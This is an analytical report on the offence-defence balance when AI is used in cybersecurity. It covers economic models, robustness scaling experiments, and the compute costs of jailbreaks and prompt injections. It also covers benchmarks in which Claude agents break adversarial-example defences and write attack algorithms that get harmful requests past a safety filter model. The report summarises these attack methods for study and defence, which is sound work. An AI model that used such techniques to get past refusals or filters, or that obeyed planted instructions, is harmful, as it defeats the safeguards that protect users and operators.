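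The last column shows that defence can raise the return on attacking it. Three units of attack add 13.3 percentage points when there is no AI defence and 17.3 when there are two units of it, because the attacker then has AI defence to erode. With more defence the increase shrinks again, since the defender's total strength outweighs what the attacker removes. Bono finds the same rise and fall in the attacker's best level of investment when the discount is moderately steep, so his model doesn't imply that more defence always provokes more attack.

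He also defines an arms race ratio *R*, the effect of the next unit of attack divided by the effect of the next unit of defence. In the example, *R* is 0.5 before anyone invests, so a unit of defence has twice the effect of a unit of attack. *R* is 2 after four units of defence and three of attack, and 3.5 if the defender goes up to eight units. A unit of attack may cost far more than a unit of defence, so an *R* above 1 doesn't mean the attacker is winning.

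### Where the contest settles

Prices determine how much each side buys. Suppose a breach costs the defender 50 times the price of a unit of defence and earns the attacker 25 times the price of a unit of attack. If the defender then buys four units and the attacker buys three, neither can do better by changing only its own investment, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The breach probability is 20%, the same as before either side bought any AI, so each is worse off by the amount it spent.

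If the attacker's unit price halves, the new equilibrium has about 7.6 units of attack and 2.9 of defence, with a breach probability of about 35%. The defender buys less because each unit now achieves less, much as the firm in Gordon and Loeb's second family stops protecting very vulnerable information. Other functions or prices could make the defender buy more.

Bono says there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest if √(*h*/δ) rises at a decreasing rate. His proof has a gap. He substitutes the defender's best response into the attacker's payoff and then maximises it, which solves the problem of an attacker who moves first and anticipates the response. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker takes the defence as given. There is still only one such equilibrium with the functions used here, but the general claim needs a different argument. His further result, that both sides' investments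 settle at the same point wherever they start, assumes that the equilibrium is unique.

He also assumes that the attacker's fixed cost of adopting AI is roughly zero today, citing open models and ready-made attack tools, but he doesn't measure it. That may be reasonable for an attacker who rents a language model to write phishing messages, but not for the malware attacker above, whose costs were nearly all up front. When fixed costs are large, enough defence could still keep an attacker from starting.

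The outcome of Bono's model depends most on how fast δ falls, but he has no data on this. If attackers can weaken a defence only slightly, the model gives a low-spending equilibrium that favours the defender. If they can weaken it quickly, both sides spend heavily. Measured scaling slopes for classifiers and language models give some indication of which case is more realistic.

### Many attack surfaces and shared signals

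An attack surface is a place where an organisation can be attacked, such as its e-mail, laptops or log-in system. Bono supposes that an organisation has *N* attack surfaces and a capacity *s* to process signals, and that each surface gets *s*/*N*<sup>ρ</sup>. When ρ is 1, the surfaces share a fixed capacity equally, as they might if a few analysts review every alert. When ρ is 0, each surface gets all of *s*, as it might if an automated system can cover a new surface without covering the others less well.

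Signals from one surface can also help on another. A strange log-in is more suspicious, for instance, if the same employee has just opened an unusual attachment. Bono uses γ, between 0 and 1, for the share of each surface's signal that the defender can use on the others. The effective signal on each surface is then

(*s*/*N*<sup>ρ</sup>)[1 + γ(*N* − 1)]

With ρ = 1 and no sharing, this is *s*/*N*, so the defence on each surface approaches zero as *N* grows. With full sharing, it is *s*, whatever the number of surfaces. Bono shows that in that case the arms race ratio at the start of the contest does not depend on *N*.

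The next table applies this to the earlier example, with four units of defence, three of attack and ρ = 1. As in Bono's model, breaches on different surfaces are independent.

| Surfaces | Sharing, γ | *R* before anyone invests | Breach probability per surface | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/a | 0.5 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 31.3% | 97.6% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 29.6% | 97.0% |
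| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 24.4% | 93.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 89.3% |

Full sharing makes each of the ten surfaces as safe as a single one. But an attacker who needs to get through only one of the ten still succeeds 89% of the time. In Bono's own equations, the breach rate grows with *N* even under full sharing, yet he writes that sharing "completely neutralized" the attacker's advantage from having more surfaces to attack. That is true of *R*, which compares the effects of one more unit on each side, but not of the chance of a breach. A little sharing also improves *R* much more than it improves security. Raising γ from 0 to 0.1 nearly halves *R* but lowers the breach probability per surface by less than two percentage points.

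The result depends on several choices in the model. The model divides the defender's signal among the surfaces but applies the attacker's investment at full strength to all of them at once. That seems reasonable for a general tool such as a language model, but less so for a search that has to start afresh against each detector. Bono also leaves out the cost of sharing. If ρ is 0, defence doesn't thin out even without sharing, so the case for sharing is much weaker for a fully automated system. How close ρ is to 1 in practice depends partly on how much review organisations still leave to people.

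Sharing also helps less when an attack touches only one surface. Bono models an attacker choosing between a powerful attack across several surfaces and a weaker one on a single surface. If the defender is good enough at connecting signals, the attacker switches to the simpler attack. This threshold follows almost directly from his assumptions, which include that the complex attack is profitable without sharing and unprofitable with enough of it. He adds that a well-funded attacker after a valuable target would change tactics rather than give up. An input that gets past one malware detector on one machine is among the simplest attacks, so sharing would mostly help to catch whatever the attacker did next.

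### From one defender to many

Bono's formulas cover one attacker and one defender. His conclusions about whole industries are conjectures, and he says he has not derived them from a model with many defenders.

Bono imagines an attacker who chooses the target with the highest expected value, which is the probability of a breach times what the breach is worth. A bank with a 5% breach probability and $1 million to steal has an expected value of $50,000, and a shop with a 40% probability and $50,000 to steal has one of $20,000. If the bank cuts its probability to 1%, its expected value falls to $10,000 and the shop becomes the better target. Because the bank has shifted some of its risk to the shop, he expects organisations to spend more on their own protection than is good for them collectively.

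Meanwhile, he expects them to share too little information with one another. Some campaigns can be seen only by combining signals from many organisations, but each organisation that contributes pays the full cost of doing so and gets only part of the benefit. Economists call this kind of shared information a public good, and markets usually supply too little of it.

Both arguments are plausible, but they leave the size of the effect unknown. The claim of overspending also depends on the attacker having a limited number of attacks. If AI makes attempts cheap enough, the attacker can attack both the bank and the shop, and the bank's defence no longer diverts much harm to the shop.

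James Bono suggests that large platforms that collect signals from many customers could provide the missing sharing. According to his Microsoft profile, he works for the company's Security division on measuring cyber risk and on the economics of the security business, including the market for security products. Microsoft would benefit if customers accepted his conclusion about platforms. Readers can check the algebra themselves, but his affiliation is a reason to scrutinise the assumptions that sharing is free and that it matters more than anything else.

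### When both sides spend more

In Bono's model, *R* always rises as the defender invests more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue instead that when both sides invest more, the growth first favours attackers and then, past some point, defenders. They define the offence-defence balance as how effective each side's investment is relative to the other's. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings in use, including the amount of damage and the incentive to attack, and questions whether it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours.

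Their main cyber example is the search for zero-days, software flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one on average until none are left. If the attacker invests *A*, the defender invests *D* and they search independently, the expected number of zero-days is

min(*N*, *A*) × [*N* − min(*N*, *D*)] ÷ *N*

The attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, and the rest of the formula is the share that the defender has missed. The table shows the results for ten flaws.

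| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker matches it | Attack effort needed for one zero-day | Attack effort as a share of defence effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 111% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 63% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 111% |
| 10 | 0 | impossible | n/a |

When both sides have searched little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. As effort grows, the defender finds most of the flaws and leaves few for the attacker. In this model the scaling slope, with effort in place of compute, is *D*/(*N* − *D*), where *D* is the number of flaws the defender has found and *N* is the total. The slope is below 1 until the defender has found half the flaws and above 1 afterwards. A slope measured at one level of effort may therefore be a poor guide to the slope at another.

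Garfinkel and Dafoe model better search tools as an increase in investment by both sides. In their model, automated bug-finding would help attackers until it became good enough for defenders to find most of their flaws faster than developers introduce new ones. They also note that defenders benefit sooner if tools tend to find the same flaws, which makes the short-term effect ambiguous. They assume a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but someone still has to repair it, which takes time and money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

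Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient, but not necessary, for the reversal. First, full coverage of a weak point stops attacks there. Second, the defender can afford full coverage of every weak point. Third, lower spending leaves gaps for the attacker to exploit. Fourth, an attack succeeds overall if and only if it succeeds at one or more weak points.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, an average of one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred. Doubling both sides' numbers doubles the number of missiles that get through. The balance never shifts in the defender's favour, because the defender can't achieve complete coverage with interceptors that never miss.

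An AI-powered defence could resemble either case. A malware detector with a modest number of distinct blind spots is like the software with ten flaws, and the defender wins by finding and fixing them all. A content filter that misses 1% of a practically unlimited supply of hostile messages is more like the missile defence. If attackers send a hundred times as many messages, a hundred times as many get through, even if the operator buys enough computing to screen them all. A second filter would help only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Since nobody can count the weaknesses of a large model, it is hard to know in advance which case applies.

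Even where more investment would eventually favour defenders, an individual organisation may not invest enough to reach that point. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. With ten flaws, if a company stays at one unit of effort while attackers go from one to five, the number of zero-days it faces rises from 0.9 to 4.5.

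## Experiments on classifiers and language models: what happens when both sides add compute

The economic models depend heavily on the scaling slope but can't determine its value. A successful attack on a single defence can't either, because it gives only the ratio of the two sides' compute at one point.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured slopes for text classifiers built from two families of openly published language models. The Pythia family has ten sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so size is almost the only difference between them. As classifiers, they range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 family is newer and more capable, and the versions used have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with one that assigns one of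 two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 labelled examples for each task.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an e-mail is spam | 98–99.5% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86–97% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 61–71% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful | 59–71% |
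| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 88–96% |

A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, with another language model judging the answers.

All the attacks added a short string of text to the message. One chose the string at random, one chose it using the model's gradients, and one chose it using only the model's outputs. The attack success rate was the share of messages that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards.

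### Model size and attack compute

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, it seemed to help a little on film reviews and on Harmless, but not on spam. Only the chat models, which had already been through safety training, became steadily more robust with size.

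The effect of attack compute was much more regular. Success rose smoothly with the compute spent, and Howe and colleagues fitted curves of the form

ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) = *c*κ<sup>*a*</sup>

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attack compute, and *c* and *a* depend on the model, task and attack. If *a* is 1, ten times the compute raises a success rate of 2% to 17%, and a hundred times the compute raises it to 67%.

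The exponent also affects how an attacker should divide a compute budget. At low success rates, ρ is roughly proportional to κ<sup>*a*</sup>. If *a* is below 1, an attacker with many messages to choose from gets more successes per FLOP from a short search on each than from a long search on one. If *a* is above 1, longer searches are better, at least until the success rate becomes high. The exponent was often smaller for larger models, so extra attack compute achieved less against them. One of the attacks on the spam filters was among the exceptions.

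### What a little adversarial training buys

The researchers then trained the classifiers to resist the attacks. In each round, they ran the attack on 200 training examples against the current model and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool, and saved a copy for testing. Recent and successful attacks were more likely to be chosen from the pool. They also strengthened the gradient-based attack during training, from about 8 search steps per example to 64, because the model soon resisted the weaker version almost every time.

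Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary messages usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on images often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

In the spam experiments, the first improvement took little compute. Before adversarial training, an attack on one message that used a millionth of the victim model's pretraining compute (the compute used to train the original language model) succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, attacks with the same compute succeeded less than 10% of the time. The table converts those shares into costs for the largest Pythia model, at the speed and price assumed earlier (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second and $2.74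 per GPU-hour).

| | Share of pretraining compute | FLOP | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100% | 2.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 14,500 hours | $40,000 |
| Adversarial training | 0.001% | 2.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 9 minutes | 40 cents |
| Attack on one message | 0.0001% | 2.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 52 seconds | 4 cents |

The ratio of attack compute to training compute depends almost entirely on which training is counted. The attack on one message used a millionth of the compute that built the model but a tenth of the compute used to defend it. The second figure is closer to the actual spending of a company that downloads Pythia for free and hardens it. A company that trains its own model from scratch spends more, but that money also pays for much besides resistance to attack.

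Training on the gradient-based attack also helped against the weaker attack that used only the model's outputs, but the protection weakened when the researchers moved the added text. When the text came 90% of the way through the message instead of at the end, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted text added at the beginning. Training on random strings gave much less protection, and it helped small models more than large ones. It lowered the gradient-based attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%.

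A company could try to catch the added text by checking for improbable wording, which takes little compute. Howe and colleagues tested this on 21 messages altered by the attack that used only the model's outputs. The attack raised the text's peak improbability in only two, and ordinary messages varied so much on this measure that any threshold would have missed many attacks or blocked many ordinary ones. They concluded that such a check might help alongside other defences but would not work by itself.

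### Measuring the slope

To compare the two sides, the researchers measured how many search steps the gradient-based attack needed to fool each saved copy of a model on 2% of the test messages, and converted the steps into FLOP per message. They plotted this figure against the compute used for adversarial training up to that point, on logarithmic axes, to get a scaling slope for each model size.

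Every slope was below 1, so the attacker could keep succeeding 2% of the time without matching the defender's increase in compute. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack at test time differed from the one in training.

The researchers published the lines without listing their slopes, so the next table uses an invented slope of 0.5. It starts with 100 GPU-hours of adversarial training and 2 GPU-hours of attack per message. If the defender then uses 16 times as much compute, the attacker needs only four times as much, because 16<sup>0.5</sup> = 4.

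| Adversarial training, GPU-hours | Attack on one message, GPU-hours | Attack as a share of training | Attack compute per success, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 100 |
| 1,600 | 8 | 0.5% | 400 |
| 25,600 | 32 | 0.125% | 1,600 |

The last column allows for failures. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker must work on about 50 messages to get one through. In the first row, one success therefore takes the attacker as much compute as the defender's adversarial training. A spammer who wants a thousand successes needs 100,000 GPU-hours in the first row and 1.6 million in the last, far more than the defender uses in either case. An attacker who needs only one success uses a sixteenth of the defender's compute in the last row.

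A slope below 1 is compatible with either result because it describes how one side's compute grows relative to the other's, but not the starting level. It also compares compute that the defender uses once with compute that the attacker uses for each message. The comparison would change again if the attacker found one string that worked on many messages. Howe and colleagues searched for a new string for each message, which makes each attack strong but prevents the attacker from reusing one search across many messages.

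### Whether larger models favour the defender

The lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left on the plot, meaning that these models took more compute to attack at the same level of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, sufficiently large models would take more compute to attack than to defend, even though the slope of the line for each size is below 1.

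Some of that shift follows from the way they count compute. Each search step and each training step costs more on a larger model, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, *N*. Suppose that the number of attack steps needed depends on the number of training rounds in exactly the same way at every size, with slope *s*. The attack compute *A* and the defence compute *D* are then related by

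*A* = *kN*<sup>1−*s*</sup>*D<sup>s</sup>*

With *s* = 0.5, a model 100 times as large would take ten times as much compute to attack for the same *D*, although it would be no better at resisting the attack after any given round. Howe and colleagues also found a real advantage for larger models, which needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness. But the larger models needed more FLOP in total, because each round used more.

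The plot also omits the compute the defender uses for pretraining, which grows with model size, and for running the model on every message, including the harmless ones. The largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so screening each message takes about 1,500 times as much compute. A defender could come out ahead of the attacker on the measured curve and still find the larger filter too expensive to use.

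The trend deserves to be taken seriously because the models span three orders of magnitude in size, which few robustness experiments do. But the largest models had only five rounds of adversarial training, compared with up to 60 for the smallest, so the lines that matter most to the extrapolation have the fewest data points. The experiments also used only one method of adversarial training, and the researchers say that a more efficient method could change the slopes in the defender's favour. Slopes can also change as spending rises, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws. The evidence supports the claim that larger classifiers gain from adversarial training, but it is too limited to predict the size at which defence would become cheaper than attack.

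### What it costs to get past a language model's refusals

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a different defence, chat models' refusals, and counted the attacker's compute more broadly. They used 200 harmful requests, gave the attacker up to ten tries at each and repeated every test with ten random seeds. The next table shows the average compute the attacker had spent per request when half the requests had succeeded, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. One TFLOP is a trillion FLOP.

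| Class of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from smallest to largest | Success within ten tries, smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 20 TFLOP | 174 TFLOP | 400 TFLOP | 20-fold | 99% and 73% |
| Rewriting by a second language model | 16 TFLOP | 34 TFLOP | 39 TFLOP | 2.5-fold | 99% and 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8 TFLOP | 13 TFLOP | 23 TFLOP | 2.8-fold | 99% and 94% |

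Gradient attacks needed much more compute against the larger model, but an attacker can choose a method that needs less. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, template attacks used about a seventeenth as much compute as gradient attacks and succeeded more often within ten tries.

Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the compute needed to run a larger model. The largest version has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the same number of search steps takes roughly 15 times as much compute. The fall in the attack's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is also more resistant to the attack.

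The 2.8-fold figure has the opposite problem, because it includes a large fixed amount of compute. After every try, a judge model with 8 billion parameters classifies the answer as harmful or not. The smallest victim needs at most about 0.3 TFLOP to generate an answer, so nearly all of the 8 TFLOP for the template attack must come from judging. If the attacker read the answers personally instead, the attack would use far less compute, but that compute would rise much more steeply with the victim's size. The success rates are again more informative than the FLOP counts, and they show that the larger model was only slightly more resistant to templates.

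Even the highest of these compute figures amounts to little money. A GPU running at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second performs 400 TFLOP in one second, which costs less than a tenth of a cent at $2.74 an hour. Half the requests had failed by that point, so each success took about two GPU-seconds, or 0.15 cents.

Those costs are probably too low. By the paper's own formula, a single verdict from the judge should take about 30 TFLOP, more than the paper reports for the whole template attack on any of the three models. The conversion also assumes an H100, but the gradient-based attack ran on one Nvidia L40S, a less powerful chip, and took 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. Even at the H100 price, that comes to 4 to 14 cents per request. On either estimate, the cost of compute alone would deter hardly any attackers.

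### When more training makes a model easier to attack

A defender can also lose robustness by adding training compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, saved after successive stages of training. The first version had only learned to predict text, and every attack succeeded on every request within ten tries. The second had also learned from examples of good answers, including refusals, and gradient attacks and rewriting attacks each succeeded on fewer than half the requests. The two later versions had more training but were less robust than the second.

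Two further stages trained the model on people's preferences between answers and then on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. The template attack's success rate within ten tries rose from 50% to 67% after the preference stage and to 90% after the final stage. By then, the other two attacks also had success rates above 50%. The extra training was mostly meant to make the model more useful, which may explain why it weakened the refusals.

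Safety training gave mixed results. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on hostile requests in ordinary language. The extra training raised the compute needed for the rewriting attack from 31 to 45 TFLOP and for templates from 21 to 25 TFLOP. But the gradient-based attack's success rate within ten tries rose from 36% to 67%. Gradient searches produce strings unlike ordinary language, so the safety training probably included nothing similar. Howe and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem when they moved the added text to the beginning of the message.

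Protection also varied by subject. Getting the safety-trained model to help with harassment took about five times as much compute as getting it to help with cybercrime. An average over all requests can therefore hide how little compute an attack needs in the subject a particular attacker cares about.

### The price of robust image classifiers

Before these experiments on text, researchers had studied how much extra compute could improve image classifiers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats and ships. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the usual limit. The best classifiers identified nearly all unaltered pictures, but the best published accuracy under attack was 71%.

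The researchers trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial pictures. Each training step included a ten-step attack and cost nine times as much as an ordinary one. They then fitted formulas to the results, one of which, for the highest-quality training pictures, has the form

loss = *u*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *w*/*M*<sup>β</sup> + *E*

Loss measures the model's errors, *N* is the number of parameters and *M* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the model and the training set grow. *E* is the loss that remains however much compute the developers use, and *u*, *w*, α and β are constants estimated from the results.

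This formula helped at modest budgets by indicating that earlier researchers had trained overly large models on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues corrected the balance and beat the previous record by about one percentage point, using the same training compute and a model less than a third of the size. With a larger budget, they reached 74%.

The fitted curve for classifiers that sort small pictures into ten classes levels off near 90% accuracy, about the same as people achieved on the attacked pictures. The researchers estimated that matching people would take about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s. Their best model took a little over 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would cost about $1.8 trillion.

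This estimate is an extrapolation across about nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure means little. It also assumes the training methods and network designs of 2024, which the researchers expected others to improve. The curve holds the attack fixed, too, so it measures what the defence gains from added compute but doesn't give a scaling slope.

Faults in the test account for some of the model's apparent failures and help explain the 90% ceiling. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best model, which GPT-4 also classified. They judged 727 invalid because the alteration had removed the original object or made it look like something else. Without those pictures, the model's accuracy rose from 74% to 79%, and the estimate for people rose from 90% to 96%. The panel was small, and a large gap between the model and people remained.

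### Spending compute when the model answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, which sells reasoning models, tested whether this extra compute makes them harder to attack. They varied the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

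In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. Giving the attacker more resources raised the success rate, but for a fixed attack, the rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened in most settings when the model answered questions from a web page containing hostile instructions. Very short reasoning sometimes protected the model by accident, because it hadn't worked through enough of the attacker's instructions to follow them.

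The method did not help much when the rule was unclear. In one test, a second language model rewrote requests for harmful information to sound innocent, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, which the target model might answer without breaking its rules. Content filters face many such cases, so the arithmetic results may be a poor guide to their performance.

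Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts per level and tried each one at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

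Going from the lowest level to the highest doubled the labour needed for a successful attack, and labour matters more to most attackers than a few GPU-seconds. But the three middle levels were about equal, and prompts found elsewhere worked almost as often at level 5 as at level 3. A scaling slope can't be estimated from the table because the levels are settings rather than amounts of compute.

The defender pays for longer reasoning on every message. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter filter that screens ten million messages a day for $150 also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each. It would process 2,500 tokens per message instead of 500, raising the daily bill to about $760. With 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the bill would be about $5,000. Models usually use chips less efficiently when writing tokens than when reading them, so the real increase would be larger. An operator could reserve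 long reasoning for suspicious messages, but attackers would then try to make their messages look ordinary. Zaremba and colleagues also describe attacks that induce a model to reason less, though an operator can watch for unusually short reasoning.

Smaller open models show a similar pattern. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Its failure rate thus fell from 65% to 25% with up to 160 times as much reasoning, or by about a third for each tenfold increase. Extra reasoning gave no clear benefit against harmful requests.

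Longer reasoning can do harm if the attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained something the attacker wanted, such as a secret key. By that measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They explain that each extra token, like each repeated attempt, is another chance to reveal something harmful. Many of these failures would do no damage in practice, because a model can mention a hostile instruction in its reasoning and then decline to follow it, though a leaked password is harmful wherever it appears.

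Pictures were a harder test. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that OpenAI's vision model misclassified 46% of a set of altered pictures with little reasoning and still misclassified 39% with the most. They propose that extra reasoning helps only when the model can already make sense of the attacked input, and that adversarial training gives it this ability.

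To test the idea, the researchers compared three related vision models: one with little or no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with heavy training. Under attack, they averaged 1%, 20% and 62% respectively on four standard tests. The researchers then told each model to ignore any text in a picture while a gradient-based attack tried to make the model repeat that text. The instruction made the first model easier to attack, made no clear difference to the second and made the third much harder to attack. This test had only two repetitions, but the researchers report the same pattern in others, including tests with a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Longer reasoning gave that model little protection until they retrained the part that processes pictures.

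McDonald and colleagues also included models with 72 and 90 billion parameters, much larger than those Howe and colleagues tested, and conclude that model size does not explain their results. If they are right, a defender can't replace adversarial training with longer reasoning and has to use both.

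## Benchmarks: AI agents set against published defences and against each other

The attacks on classifiers and chat models used so little compute that skilled labour was probably the attacker's main expense. AI agents may now be reducing that expense too. An agent is a language model that can run code, read the results and decide what to try next. By 2021, before these agents existed, researchers had programs that built attacks on image classifiers by trying combinations of human-written components. A specialist still had to get the defence's code working and write any missing components.

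### Research code and classroom exercises

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can carry out a whole attack on defences that protect image classifiers against adversarial examples. The agent gets a defence's source code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how far it may change each one, and must alter the pictures so that the classifier gets them wrong. It has white-box access and no limit on time or compute. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was on the original pictures.

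The researchers searched 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described distinct defences and came with public code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. They got 51 implementations from 46 papers to work. They then added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible.

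| Agent | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). The 13% refers to 6 of 51 defences, which is closer to 12%. A caption in the earlier version gives 9 defences instead of 6.

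The exercises and the research code contain the same kind of defence, so the gap is mostly due to the state of the code. The researchers had the agent work in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form and calculated gradients through 22 of them. A simple one-step attack worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had begun to attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that it doesn't have.

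Much of the work of breaking a research defence is therefore ordinary software engineering, which agents have been learning quickly. Carlini and colleagues note that scores on a well-known software-repair benchmark had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. Other failures had more to do with attacking. For example, the agent never worked out how to correct a defence's gradients when they pointed in useless directions.

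Scores on the exercises were a poor guide to scores on the research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. The comparison between the two Sonnet models is weaker evidence because they differ by only five defences in each group, and chance could explain either difference.

The attempts were cheap, with model fees averaging $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for OpenAI's o1, including failed attempts. If an attempt cost the same on exercises and research defences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 68 cents per broken exercise and $4.34 per broken research defence. o1 broke only three research defences, at about $64 each. These figures exclude GPU time and the researchers' work designing the agent. The design work mattered a great deal, since general-purpose coding agents had broken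 none of the defences. Still, $4.34 would pay for only about three minutes of a specialist's time at the $15,000 a month assumed earlier.

These scores are old for such a fast-moving field, as the benchmark's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testing newer models wouldn't remove the benchmark's other limits. Some of the defences already had published attacks, although giving the agent the attack paper didn't help it much. The researchers may also have run some defences with poor settings, so they warn that a successful attack doesn't prove the original defence fails. Research code also lacks the rate limits, account bans and second layers of checking that a company can put around a model.

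### Agents that write attack methods

An agent can also save labour by improving the search method itself. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 published attack algorithms, their past results and a program that tested new algorithms on a fixed compute budget. The agent then wrote and tested 100 versions of its own. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model OpenAI designed to filter other models' inputs and outputs.

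The researchers ran the experiment twice. The best algorithms from the two runs got 75% and 80% of 40 unseen harmful requests past the filter, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. Each attack had a budget of 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which would take about 12 minutes and cost 57 cents at the speed and price assumed earlier. If every attack used its whole budget, the better of the two new algorithms reduced the compute cost per success from $1.20 to 71 cents. The test runs that led to it had a combined budget of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, or 19 cents, excluding the cost of running Claude.

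A method developed on one model can also work on others. The researchers had Claude develop algorithms on three small language models, with random text as the target, then tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model adversarially trained to ignore planted instructions. The best of Claude's algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier algorithm, after automated tuning, succeeded in 82%. An attacker could therefore develop an algorithm on small models and pay to run the large one only at the end. The algorithm needs the attacked model's parameters, so this doesn't work against a closed service.

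The agents depended heavily on people's earlier work. Claude's error score was 0.12 with the full library, but 2.12 when it started with a single published algorithm and internet access. Most of its progress came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and new ideas were rare. Specialists had already done the expensive research and published it, so attackers can use it for free.

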